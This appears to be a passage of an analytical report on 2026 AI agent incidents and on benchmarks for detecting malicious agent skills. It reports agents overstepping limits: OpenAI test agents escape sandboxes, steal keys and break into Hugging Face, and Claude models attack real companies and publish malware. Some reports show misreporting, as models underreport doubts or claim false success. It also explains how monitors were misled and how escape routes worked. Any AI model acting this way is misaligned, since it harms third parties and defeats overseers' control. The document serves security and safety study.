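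By 13 July the agents had run commands on 41 of these servers, gained root access to at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from a single server to administrator-level control across several clusters (groups of connected machines) in less than 13 hours. OpenAI had intended each agent to work alone, but Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that studied the agents' transcripts with the evaluation group METR, counted about 1,200 agents on the message board and about 700 that attacked Hugging Face.

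None of OpenAI's controls stopped the attack. OpenAI had monitors that read models' reasoning for signs of misconduct, but it did not run them on these tests. Hugging Face detected the intruders and shut them out. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that serious signals now reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week. This improvement may be a response to the timing of the break-in, most of which took place over a weekend.

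### How OpenAI found out

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a worried customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

Meanwhile, agents were breaking into OpenAI's own network again. On 13 July they had stolen the key that Artifactory uses to sign login tokens, which let them make themselves administrators whenever they wanted. OpenAI did not notice until 12:03 UTC on 19 July, when its monitoring tool reported unusual calls connected with Artifactory's accounts. By 14:43 agents were using stolen credentials to read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, from the company's cloud secret store. By 15:59 they had used a publicly known flaw in the Linux kernel to take full control of one of the underlying machines. Responders began stopping the test runs at 17:37, more than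 five and a half hours after the alert, and much of the worst damage to OpenAI's own network happened during that time. The agents exploited familiar weaknesses, including an unpatched kernel shared by containers and stored credentials that gave access to too many systems.

On the same day, agents running on a different unreleased model found the stolen signing key in a part of Artifactory that anyone in the environment could read, and used it to become administrators. The first key theft that OpenAI records took place a week after the rebuild, so the key probably came from the second compromise, which nobody had discovered yet. Horatau instead blames the cleanup after the first compromise for leaving the key there.

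On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face logins among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because its intruder had used them, and had found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory in its own records. OpenAI stopped the tests across its research environment and announced its involvement on 21 July. OpenAI had learned of the break-in a week after it happened (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

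OpenAI's two accounts of 26 August differ slightly on the missed signals. In the technical report, OpenAI wrote that some of them "could have" triggered an earlier response, but in the public summary it wrote "should have". The second wording fits the events better because responders had identified the message board on 27 June.

### What OpenAI changed

On 20 July, OpenAI began to require a micro VM, a small virtual machine, for every run in this research environment. At first, OpenAI denied the runs all outbound network access. It also blocked their access to Artifactory and later removed the service from the environment.

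A micro VM makes it harder for agents to exploit a kernel shared by containers, as they did on 19 July. It would not have prevented the message board, the internet access in May or the attack on Hugging Face, because the agents used a service they were allowed to contact for all three. Removing Artifactory and blocking outbound traffic mattered more for those incidents.

Agents can also escape from virtual machines. *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a test by the security company Trail of Bits in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber model repeatedly got out of one. The tester concluded that an "off-the-shelf VM" has too many parts that can be attacked, including harmless-looking ones such as a display. Micro VMs generally leave out most of these parts, so the result applies less strongly to them.

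For the longer term, OpenAI is adding two independent layers of network limits, one at the sandbox and one in the surrounding infrastructure, and is preventing runs from changing either. High-risk runs are not allowed to reach the internet even indirectly through another service, as the agents did with Artifactory, although some can still get cached web content.

OpenAI also extended its monitoring of models' reasoning and actions to all training and testing in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. Staff now receive the most serious alerts at any hour and are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI says the new monitors would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because OpenAI improved the monitors after the incident specifically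 to recognise the behaviour involved. An alarm also helps only if somebody acts on it, and nobody did so adequately on 27 June.

### Another escape in September

An incident soon tested the new arrangements. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, reports that on 20 September an agent in a training sandbox used a gap in the network filtering to send questions to an outside chatbot. An alert went off about 12 minutes after the agent first got through, and an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. An automatic stop should have followed but failed, so the agent kept running until employees shut it down manually, roughly 150 minutes after the alert.

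OpenAI had clearly become better at detecting escapes since May, when internet access continued for weeks, but it had improved less at stopping them. If this alert belonged to the most serious class, staff missed the 30-minute target by about two hours. OpenAI paused all training, testing and tool use of its most capable models and abandoned training this one.

On 23 October OpenAI announced that it was resuming frontier training with stronger defences. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes offline environments for training and testing, with several layers of isolation. OpenAI also used a large amount of computing power to have its strongest models attack these boundaries. These deliberate attacks revealed the same kinds of failure as in the summer, including escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and communication between tasks that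 were supposed to be isolated.

In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described sandboxes as one layer of protection alongside alignment tests, monitoring and incident response. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reports that OpenAI now monitors all internal model use that involves tools, and that the incident showed that isolation alone is not enough for highly capable models.

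### Would a better sandbox have been enough?

Horatau disputes that lesson, arguing that the incident was an ordinary failure of segregation, which means keeping systems apart so that trouble in one can't spread to the others. OpenAI took a model trained to find flaws and put it in an environment that was not built for hostile code. Engineers have dealt with sandbox escapes for more than 30 years. Browser designers, for example, assume that somebody will eventually get out, so they add further barriers to limit the damage. Haldar, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, likewise considers the incident more of a systems problem than an alignment problem, meaning a problem with the model's aims.

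The record gives this side a lot of support. The agents didn't need to exploit a flaw to use the message board, and the kernel flaw they used on 19 July was public knowledge. Responders saw agents moving through the network and let them continue. Established practice addresses these failures with minimal permissions, prompt patching, and stopping a test when it leaves its boundary. OpenAI also ran the test without the instructions and software that its products already used. In early experiments, it found that running agents with them can reduce their tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold.

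Ajeya Cotra of METR, who took part in the outside investigation, told Sabin (2026) in *AI labs are facing an agent control problem* that concentrating only on securing test environments is a "losing battle". A company can strengthen its sandboxes, but in six months its agents will be much more capable, and if they are still inclined to cheat, they will search just as hard for the remaining holes. Cotra therefore wants researchers and governments to develop common standards for training models without that inclination.

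Cotra's case is strongest on what happened after each repair. OpenAI fixed Artifactory on 5 and 6 July, and the agents had another way out by 8 July. It tightened its network controls in the summer, and an agent found a gap in September. The agents also found several flaws that neither OpenAI nor JFrog had known about. A conventional security team might expect a few skilled people to look for such flaws over weeks or months, whereas OpenAI had many agents that rarely gave up and that passed on what they learned.

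In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green considers both sides of the dispute. He strongly criticises OpenAI's security work, both for doing nothing about the message board in May and for rebuilding Artifactory in July without fixing a kernel flaw that had been public for weeks. But he also points out that Anthropic and Google have had similar incidents and that agents were still getting out of OpenAI's sandboxes in September, so one company's carelessness can't be the whole explanation.

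Green is also concerned about the text that passed between the agents. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), Green observes that the instructions agents left in the shared package cache changed what other agents did, and that email, Slack messages or shared documents could carry such instructions between people's personal agents. This is a difficulty for Horatau's position, because segregation can't remove a shared channel that is part of a product's purpose. OpenAI could remove a package service from its tests, but an assistant that can't read its owner's email is not much use.

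The ordinary explanation seems better for the events of May to July, because several known precautions were missing and any one of two or three of them might well have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. It is less convincing as a forecast. Established practice will be enough only if defenders can find and close gaps faster than more capable agents can find new ones, and OpenAI's October exercise can be read either way. Agents escaped from hardened virtual machines, as Cotra would expect, but they did so during a deliberate search for weaknesses, which Horatau's profession has long recommended.

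## Anthropic's security tests that reached the real internet

In 2026, Claude models reached the internet from security tests because a configuration mistake had left the connection open. Unlike OpenAI's agents, which exploited flaws to get out of their sandbox that year, they did not break out of anything. The Claude models then broke into the real systems of outside organisations while working on exercises about invented companies. Anthropic disclosed three such incidents on 30 July and a fourth on 9 September.

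### Four exercises and what they could reach

All four were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a target machine and retrieve secret text, the flag. Irregular, a security-testing company, built the environments, which should have let Claude reach only its fictional targets. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), a misunderstanding between the two companies left internet access open, and neither knew. The prompts stated that Claude had no internet access but did not specify which systems it was allowed to attack. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the filters that block cyberattacks in Anthropic's products.

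The earliest incident, in January 2026, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The model accidentally gave its target the same network address as another machine, which made the target unreachable and the task impossible. It tried to abandon the task, but a fault in Anthropic's testing software blocked the command, and seven later attempts also failed. Meanwhile, the model found a way onto the internet and into an outside party's machine, where it gained administrator access, collected more credentials and read one person's private information. The run ended when the model used up its allowance of text.

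An internal research model lost its target too, because the test environment shut down the target machine after 24 hours. The model reached its targets through a gateway, and the targets had unrestricted internet access. While searching for the missing machine, it scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's systems, where it downloaded files and installed a means of remote control. It eventually recognised the company's name, classified the company as out of scope and stopped.

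Claude Opus 4.7 had to find the name of a user on a fictional company's chat application. Its container was connected directly to the internet. In four runs, it made no progress against the intended target, found a real company with nearly the same name and attacked that instead. It took login details and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In the most aggressive run, it also deleted a user's account. In July, Anthropic considered this damage the most serious of the first three incidents.

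Claude Mythos 5 got online with credentials that it found inside the exercise. A document in the exercise told the invented company's staff to install a software package that did not exist, so Mythos 5 published a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Getting it published took most of the run and included a search for money to pay for a phone number. PyPI removed the package within an hour, but fifteen real systems had already installed it. Anthropic believes that all fifteen belonged to security companies that install new packages in sandboxes to check them, the same kind of test that examiners run on suspect skills. On one of these systems, the package had access to a working credential. It sent the credential to Mythos 5, which used it to enter the security company's live database.

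### The search through old transcripts

Anthropic began its review and stopped its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, two days after OpenAI announced its part in the attack on Hugging Face. By the next day it had identified three incidents among 141,006 runs in which Claude could have had internet access. It notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July. Neither Anthropic, which had the transcripts, nor the two organisations it managed to reach had noticed the intrusions. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admits that it generally reviewed only a sample of test transcripts, after the tests had run.

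Anthropic used AI agents for this first search, and the agents missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. The set contained the January incident. Staff found these transcripts in August while collecting material for METR, which had agreed to investigate independently. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many unrelated to cybersecurity. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed them. This search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

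The wider search makes it less likely that another large incident went undetected, but it could have missed one. A script can contact an outside server without printing the address, so the first scan might not detect it. Finding the four known incidents again is also a weak check of the search. A search that missed half of all incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time, and Anthropic already knew about these four when it designed the search.

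The second stage depended on Claude's judgement, and a model's reasoning can mislead a reviewer. When Anthropic tested one of its monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because Mythos 5's reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. But removing the reasoning would not always help, because the monitor would probably have missed the research model's attack if that model had not written that it had caused harm. Auto mode's classifier, which never receives the model's explanations, would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's.

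Evidence of the malicious package also comes from outside Anthropic. Hakan (2026) reports in *Edition 14* that a member of an online group that tracks AI agents had identified the package on PyPI. Anthropic has published the transcript of the run involving the package, but in July it withheld the other transcripts to protect the organisations concerned.

### Did Claude believe it was in a simulation?

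In July Anthropic said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude had believed, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems were simulated. In September it conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude wrote. It now blames both the open connection and two forms of misalignment: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify carrying on, and recklessness, a tendency to keep trying to solve the task even when this could do harm.

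The evidence of biased reasoning is strongest for Mythos 5. Early in its run, the model reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then concluded that the internet was simulated, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026. When security scanners installed the package, the model took them for scripted actors in the exercise.

Anthropic showed each tool result from the run, without its context, to separate copies of Mythos 5, which judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the run, Mythos 5 had clearly described the evidence as real after only about 1% of its actions. This comparison probably exaggerates the bias, because Anthropic asked the copies directly whether each result was real, and they had not read a prompt saying there was no internet access. A model that has read such a prompt has some reason to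 think a realistic website is part of the exercise.

A second experiment is more convincing because it measured what the model did. Anthropic restarted the run just before Mythos 5 committed to the upload and added stronger signs that the internet was real. The share of restarts in which Mythos 5 acknowledged that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it kept acting outside the sandbox stayed at about 45%. Only an explicit statement that the server was live on the public internet reliably stopped the planned upload, and even then, in 22% of restarts, Mythos 5 looked for a simulated place to upload the package. So its stated belief influenced its actions less than Anthropic assumed in July. However, the restarts included the model's earlier misbehaviour, which may have encouraged it to continue.

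The research model also discounted evidence, though less severely. It spent a long time testing whether the internet was real, and wrongly concluded that it was in a sealed replica. It read 31% of the evidence from this period as real, while a separate copy that saw each piece alone read 66% as real.

Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that the company was real but assumed that the exercise allowed the attack. When Anthropic inserted a record showing that the company had existed for years, the model acted against it about as often as before. A notice that access was not permitted cut the rate from about 69% to 23%, and nearly all of the remaining actions were harmless reading. An explicit prohibition from the operator cut the rate to zero. The early Opus 4.6 never described its surroundings as simulated or questioned whether it had permission. Anthropic's finding that Claude discounted signs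 of the real internet therefore fits two of the four models well, while the other two mainly ignored whether they were authorised.

In July Anthropic also took some comfort from the research model's decision to stop, since it was the newest of the three. But when Anthropic restarted the run from that point and let the model take up to ten more actions, the model backed off in only 5.5% of the restarts. The transcript accurately recorded the original run, but a single run is poor evidence of what a model usually does.

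### The finding of no concealment

Anthropic found that Claude never tried to conceal evidence of its actions in the four incidents. Transcripts are fairly good evidence for this, because deleting a log or disabling a monitor normally takes a tool call, which the transcript records. But the transcript doesn't record everything a script does while running.

They are much weaker evidence on whether Claude was open about its doubts. When Anthropic interrupted the Mythos 5 run to ask about real-world harm, the model acknowledged the possibility 13% of the time, but 27% of the time when told that no operator would read the answer. Anthropic also used interpretability tools, which try to read a model's internal state. In 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 called its surroundings simulated (19%), one tool's output suggested that the model was representing them as real. Anthropic treats this as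 inconclusive because the tool's output can include invented details. It found no evidence that Mythos 5 knew it was being misleading, but the higher rate of acknowledgment when the model was promised privacy gives some reason to suspect that it did not fully report its doubts.

The finding also covers only these four incidents, and in a separate exercise Mythos 5 was evidently willing to deceive people outside the test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had deliberately given the model internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. Constantin (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*, reports that the model used fake accounts to pressure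 the maintainer of a real software project.

### Meta and Google

Irregular's environments were also involved in incidents at other companies. On 5 August Meta confirmed that its Muse Spark model had got online during a test and exploited a vulnerability in another company's systems. ABC7 San Francisco's *Meta says AI model hacked into another company's systems during cybersecurity testing* (2026) quotes Irregular as saying that this was the "exact same" problem Anthropic had disclosed, and that it did not involve a sandbox escape. According to ComplexDiscovery, Irregular also ran the environment in a separate OpenAI incident, reported on 4 August.

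Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May, according to The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026). It guessed passwords in one case and found credentials in a public repository in the other two. Google confirmed this only in September, after a newspaper reported it, although Irregular says it notified all the affected labs in late July. The model reportedly took no information, according to *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026). Google says Gemini stopped in all three cases when it identified the companies as real. That is better than most of Claude's runs but, as with the research model, a few runs that ended well don't establish how often the model would stop.

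### Broken boundaries and missing ones

If an agent breaks a boundary, the operator can repair the flaw, strengthen the isolation or add another barrier, but these fixes don't help if the boundary never existed. A better virtual machine would not have prevented Anthropic's incidents, because the environment allowed the connections. A missing boundary is also harder to notice, since an agent that uses a permitted connection may not set off an alarm. The operator therefore has to check before the run whether the boundary exists.

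The distinction also affects what can be learned about a model from an incident. Claude used connections that nothing blocked, though two of the models had to search for them, so it did not overcome a barrier as an agent does when it exploits a flaw to get out. Its actions on other people's systems once it was online were the worrying part of its conduct.

Testers also cannot rely on newer models to notice that a connection is real. In simulated exercises with no permitted solution, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about a third of runs, compared with 82% for Mythos 5. These rates are probably inflated, because another model was trying to provoke such behaviour. The two newer models took these actions only after concluding that the environment was simulated. That conclusion was correct here but would have been wrong in Irregular's exercises.

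In August Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to let the sandbox connect only to the model's own API by default, and to verify this before every evaluation. It also asked them to have the model look for weaknesses in the configuration and then try to escape, under close supervision, without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox. These checks have to cover the whole environment, because the research model got online through its target machines, and a test of its own machine's direct connection could have missed that route.

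Prompts should define the scope and state limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims about the environment. An instruction still applies if the configuration is wrong, whereas the false claim in these tests gave Claude a reason to think that the real internet was simulated. But instructions can become less effective over a long run. When Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 of its scope immediately before an action, the model stopped 90% of the time, compared with 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier. Anthropic therefore also asks for live monitoring that ends a run when the model leaves its scope.

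Testers should also confirm that the task is solvable, since agents that can't finish a task often look for other ways to do it. The research model and the early Opus 4.6 lost access to their targets during the run, which a check beforehand would not have caught, so they also needed a way to give up. When Anthropic replayed the research model's run with a command for ending an impossible task and a promise of no penalty, the model quit every time within four turns of discovering that its target was gone.

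## MalSkillBench and the proof that a skill is malicious

To measure how well a detector finds malicious skills, a tester needs a set of skills already known to be malicious or harmless. Labeling the set with an earlier detector is easiest, but the score then mostly measures how often the new detector agrees with the old one, including where the old one is wrong.

Existing detectors also disagree with one another. Koc, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *ClawHub Security Signals*, compared three scanners on 67,453 ClawHub skills. Of these skills, 52.8% were flagged by at least one scanner, but only 0.69% by all three. *Context Matters* reports that only 33 of 27,111 skills on another marketplace were flagged by all five scanners. One reason is that scanners look for different things. VirusTotal, which runs dozens of antivirus engines over a skill's files, flagged 72.8% of the skills that ClawHub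 had classed as malicious. NVIDIA's SkillSpector, which looks mainly for risky instructions and permissions, flagged 6.8% of them. ClawHub's own verdicts can't settle these disagreements because they come from a language model that receives the scanners' results. Koc and colleagues therefore call them "silver" labels and advise against treating them as ground truth.

Running a skill gives evidence that doesn't depend on a scanner's classification. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) describes a small trial of 25 skills that static analysis had flagged with high confidence. Eighteen behaved maliciously, four gave unclear results, and three were false alarms, all tools for security testers with a legitimate reason to read credentials. In June 2026, Guo, Jia and colleagues used this method on thousands of skills and published the result as *MalSkillBench*, a benchmark with a fixed set of cases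 for comparing detectors.

### How MalSkillBench tests a skill

Guo and colleagues had a language model write most of the malicious skills, after choosing a version of the model that no longer refused such requests. Each skill hides an attack behind the name, description and structure of a harmless one. The attacks cover 108 combinations of where the attack sits (in code, in written instructions, or split between the two), what it does and how it is inserted. The model also lists the signs that should appear if the attack works, such as a file the skill will open or an address it will contact.

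The test runs in a Docker container. OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, loads the skill and receives an ordinary request that fits the skill's advertised purpose. For up to six minutes, monitoring tools record the network, file and process events of the agent and every program it starts. They also save the agent's text.

Fixed rules then compare this record with the list of expected signs. If the attack involves code, the rules check the recorded events for the listed addresses, files and commands. If the attack consists only of instructions, they check the agent's text for refusals and for telltale phrases, such as those indicating that the agent has taken on a false identity. A second language model, GPT-5.4-mini, also reviews every run and gives a confidence level for each expected behaviour. Its answer counts only for behaviours that the rules have not already confirmed.

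The rule for accepting a skill S is:

S passes ⇔ ∃ e ∈ E : m(e) ∨ c(e) ≥ θ, with θ = 0.7

Here E is the set of expected behaviours, m(e) is true if the rules found a sign of behaviour e, and c(e) is the model's confidence, between 0 and 1, that e occurred. A skill passes if either the rules or the model confirms at least one expected behaviour. If it fails, the generating model gets an explanation and can revise the skill up to three times.

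### What the rule lets in

This acceptance rule is lenient, so it keeps many working attacks that a stricter one would lose. When an attack takes an unexpected form, the rules miss it but the model can recognise it. However, a skill can pass without completing its attack. If reading a password file and sending it away are listed as separate behaviours, reading the file is enough to pass.

The chance of wrongly admitting a skill also grows with each check, because one mistaken confirmation is enough to admit it. Suppose a skill has five expected behaviours and the check wrongly confirms each 2% of the time, independently of the others. If the skill did none of them, it would still pass about 10% of the time, and each revision would give it another chance to pass.

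This is probably a minor problem for attacks in code. The median accepted skill of this type had seven matching signs, so few of these labels can depend on one doubtful match. Guo and colleagues verified 94.5% of the skills with injected code, 91.9% of those that split the attack between code and instructions, and 75.8% of those with injected instructions. These percentages measure how often the generating model produced an attack that worked on this agent, after any revisions, not how accurate the check is.

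The evidence for injected instructions is weaker. The check counts an attack as confirmed if the agent either follows the instructions or recognises and refuses them. A refusal is reasonable evidence that the skill contains something suspicious, but it is still only the agent's opinion, like the verdict of any other detector. Of the 1,300 accepted skills of this type, 360 contain instructions for actions outside the conversation, such as stealing credentials or encrypting files. According to the published procedure, the check relies on the agent's text even for these, and an agent can report an action that it never carried out.

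### What the set contains

The benchmark has 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 benign ones. Of the malicious skills, 3,214 are generated skills that passed the test: 1,346 with injected code, 1,300 with injected instructions and 568 with both. Another 703 are real skills that Guo and colleagues collected from public marketplaces, and the remaining 27 come from the test suites of existing detectors.

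Execution therefore supports 81% of the malicious labels, all of them for generated skills. Those skills were already known to be malicious because their makers had put the attacks there, and the test runs show that the attacks work. The purpose of the real skills had to be established, and two researchers did this by reading the files. A test run might not have helped with many of them. ClawHavoc's password stealer, for instance, was a program for Apple computers and would not have run in a Linux container.

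Reading skills has proved less reliable than the benchmark's figures suggest. Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*, removed duplicates from the 703 real skills and were left with 193. They confirmed 148 as malicious and reclassified 19 as benign. The other 26 had unclear intent or were risky without being malicious.

Yang and colleagues also reviewed the 157 skills that *Do Not Mention This to the User* had confirmed as malicious by their behaviour. They agreed on only 95 and judged 34 benign. Reviewers can disagree even with a record of the run, because it shows what a skill did but not why. For example, one harmless skill makes phone calls for its user and sends its access key to the service that issued the key. A log would show the same kind of event if a skill were stealing the key. Yang and colleagues therefore judge harm and intent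 separately, and call a skill malicious only if its design shows an intent to compromise the user.

The benign labels have had the least checking. Guo and colleagues labelled the most downloaded skills on ClawHub benign based on their popularity and the marketplace's own screening, so these labels come partly from earlier detectors. *Do Not Mention This to the User* describes a much smaller test, for which researchers read and ran each of 150 apparently benign skills and replaced twelve that they disagreed about. If the benchmark's 4,000 benign-labelled skills contain a similar share of doubtful cases, some of the false alarms it counts against detectors may be correct.

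The harmless skills used to disguise attacks also came from a different marketplace (SkillsMP) than the benign set (ClawHub). A detector trained on this data could learn to tell the marketplaces apart instead of learning to recognise attacks. *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026), a separate collection, shows how large such an effect can be. Its best trained detector scored 0.932 out of 1 on a random sample of the data but 0.665 on sources excluded from its training data, where it flagged 62.4% of the benign skills as malicious.

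### How the detectors did

Guo and colleagues tested nine detectors made for skills, some in more than one mode. The table gives results for five of the detectors. For the Sentry and Cisco scanners, it shows results from the modes that use a language model.

| Detector | Found, all 3,944 malicious skills | Found, 703 real skills | Wrongly flagged, 4,000 benign skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry Skill Scanner | 98.4% | at least 92% | 23.4% |
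| Cisco Skill Scanner | 92.7% | 98.2% | 36.6% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 86.6% | 74.0% | 15.5% |
| Snyk Agent Scan | 28.7% | 77.2% | 2.1% |
| VirusTotal | 21.6% | 87.9% | 0.1% |

The detectors that found most of the attacks also flagged many harmless skills. Most of them had more trouble with attacks in written instructions than with attacks in code. AI-Infra-Guard, for example, found 99.2% of the attacks in code but 74.8% of those in instructions. Sentry's scanner found 97.6% of the attacks in instructions, which contradicts the claim in the paper's abstract that the strongest detector "collapses" on them.

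VirusTotal's score depends heavily on which skills are in the test. VirusTotal is good at recognising known malware, and most of the real skills come from a few campaigns that deliver it. Two accounts are responsible for 81% of the real skills. As Guo and colleagues point out, a test on real skills alone would make VirusTotal look like a good general detector, even though it finds hardly any attacks of other kinds. But they overstate the change when they conclude that such a test ranks the detectors almost in reverse. Their results for individual behaviours imply that Sentry's scanner found at least 92% of the real skills, so it would still have beaten VirusTotal.

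### Requiring a harmful trace

Another June 2026 study, *Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems* (Hossain, Puppala and colleagues), sets a stricter standard of proof. A language model first reads each skill and scores its risks. A skill that looks risky is labelled "Suspicious". It becomes "Malicious" only if a sandbox run leaves a concrete trace of harm that the examiner can attribute to the skill.

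They applied this method to 100 ClawHub skills and counted 78 as malicious and 22 as benign. They ran only the ten that both their own model and a marketplace scanner had flagged. Six skills reached the "Malicious" verdict, so by the study's own standard of proof, it confirmed 8% of the 78. The study still reports that the method missed none of the 78, because it counts "Suspicious" as a detection.

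The labels behind this comparison are also circular. Public scanners had already flagged the skills labelled malicious, and the skills labelled benign show none of the risk indicators on the study's own list. A perfect score may therefore show little more than that the method reproduces the definitions it started from.

The agent in most of the runs was GPT-3.5-turbo, a model from 2023, so the results are hard to apply to current agents. An old model may follow a crude instruction that a newer one would refuse, but it may also fail at a long task and so not complete an attack that a more capable agent would. Hossain and colleagues sent the agent both ordinary and hostile prompts. In the most severe case, the agent overwrote a skill's instructions with harmful text and scheduled ten recurring jobs, but the harmful text had come from the tester's prompt. This shows that the agent was easily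 manipulated and perhaps that the skill was poorly protected, but not that the skill's author meant any harm.

A run with a Claude Sonnet model is better evidence because the tester made a routine request, asking a skill that supposedly handled updates to check a version. The agent tried to install an unrelated trading program and failed only because it lacked administrator rights, then carried on for another seven minutes. Another skill could not work at all because a program it required was missing, yet the agent reported success on all ten tasks. Examiners therefore need more than the agent's own account.

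### The same skill with different agents

*AgentTrap* (Zhuang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tests how agents handle skills already known to be malicious. In each of 91 tasks, an agent gets an ordinary request and an installed skill containing an attack. Ten of the attacks come from real ClawHub skills, and the researchers built the others into popular harmless skills. False credentials and simulated servers keep the attacks from doing real damage. Another 50 tasks use harmless skills to catch agents that avoid attacks by refusing everything.

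The researchers decide before each run what would count as a successful attack, so that they can't reinterpret a strange run afterwards. They sort the runs into five outcomes: the attack succeeded; the agent or its software blocked it; the agent never reached it; the agent reached the relevant steps but the record shows neither harm nor a block; or the evidence was inconclusive. These categories keep them from crediting an agent with a defence when it was only lucky or incompetent.

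Many agents carried out the attacks as if they were part of the job. With only a simple set of tools, Kimi K2.6 did so in 75 of the 91 tasks and blocked five. The software around the model also made a large difference:

| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Attack succeeded | Blocked | Not reached | No evidence | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With simple tools | 17 | 30 | 3 | 39 | 2 |
| In Claude Code | 33 | 56 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

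In Claude Code, the model got far enough to encounter the attack in almost every task, so more attacks succeeded and more were blocked. An examiner who counted both followed and refused attacks as confirmation, as MalSkillBench does, would confirm 47 of the 91 skills with the simple tools and 89 in Claude Code, even though the model is the same. An examiner who required actual harm would confirm 17 with the simple tools and 33 in Claude Code. A failure to confirm a skill can therefore result as much from the agent in the sandbox as from the skill.

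### Language models as judges of a run

AgentTrap and MalSkillBench both use GPT-5.4-mini to judge runs that fixed rules can't decide. In AgentTrap, direct evidence such as a changed file or a recorded transmission takes priority. The model has to cite the parts of the record that support its verdict, and a low-confidence verdict counts as inconclusive. Zhuang and colleagues say the judge is not "a ground-truth oracle", and they publish the full records so others can judge the runs again.

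*Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) found that language models misjudged between 9% and 24% of runs by agents operating phones. The rate for malicious skills could be higher or lower, but a similar error rate would be serious for MalSkillBench's injected instructions, where most of the evidence comes from the judge. The judge's median confidence in the accepted cases was 0.97, but high confidence doesn't guarantee that its verdicts are correct.

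A manual check is more reassuring. Two researchers examined 300 of the accepted skills, 100 for each place an attack can appear, and agreed on all of them. If they found no errors in the 100 with injected instructions, the true error rate for that group is probably below about 3%. But they could see the test's evidence, so they might have repeated some of its mistakes. They also examined only accepted skills, so the check does not cover attacks that the test wrongly rejected.

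The choice of judge can matter a great deal. When Hossain and colleagues gave the same skills to four models, the share flagged as vulnerable ranged from 35% to 95%. The models read the skills rather than records of runs, and all four were fairly old or small. Still, if the 95% refers to the same 100 skills, the model that produced it flagged at least 17 of the 22 benign ones.

Two of the detectors that MalSkillBench scores, AI-Infra-Guard and Cisco's scanner, ran on GPT-5.4-mini, which was also used in verification. These detectors might more easily catch skills that the model had already identified as attacks during verification. The advantage can't have been large, since both detectors did worse on injected instructions than on code.

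### Attacks that do not fire

MalSkillBench includes only attacks that work in a sandbox. Its test rejected 543 of 3,757 generated skills, including 414 with injected instructions. Some were surely broken, and excluding them improves the benchmark. Others may have failed only because of the particular agent, request or six-minute limit used in the test. Only 62.5% of the instructions hidden by covert means, such as invisible characters, passed, compared with 89.7% where the whole skill served as a disguise. The benchmark therefore contains fewer of the best-hidden attacks than were generated for it.

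The revisions also favour attacks that act quickly and leave clear traces, because a skill with no observable behaviour went back to the generating model with advice on how to make its actions visible. Real attackers often want to act slowly and leave few traces, and some write skills that stay dormant until a particular condition is met.

This bias may be small for a scanner that only reads files, because it can read an attack whether or not the attack runs. The bias matters more for systems that run the skill, such as SkillDetonate, which researchers have also scored on this set. Nearly all the generated attacks in the set have already behaved maliciously in one sandbox, so such a system is likely to score higher on them than on skills that weren't selected this way.

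## SkillDetonate and the tracking of secrets through a test run

SkillDetonate runs a suspect skill in a sandbox and tracks where any secrets that the skill reads end up. Ji and colleagues built it after finding that install-time scanners are easy to evade, and published it in July 2026. Its verdict depends on what the agent and the skill's programs do with files and the network, not on how the skill looks.

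The practice of test-running marketplace add-ons predates agents. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) mentions one system that ran 48,332 browser extensions in 2014 and another that ran 30,801 voice-assistant skills in 2020. Agent skills are harder to trace, partly because some of their instructions are in ordinary language.

### What scanners get wrong

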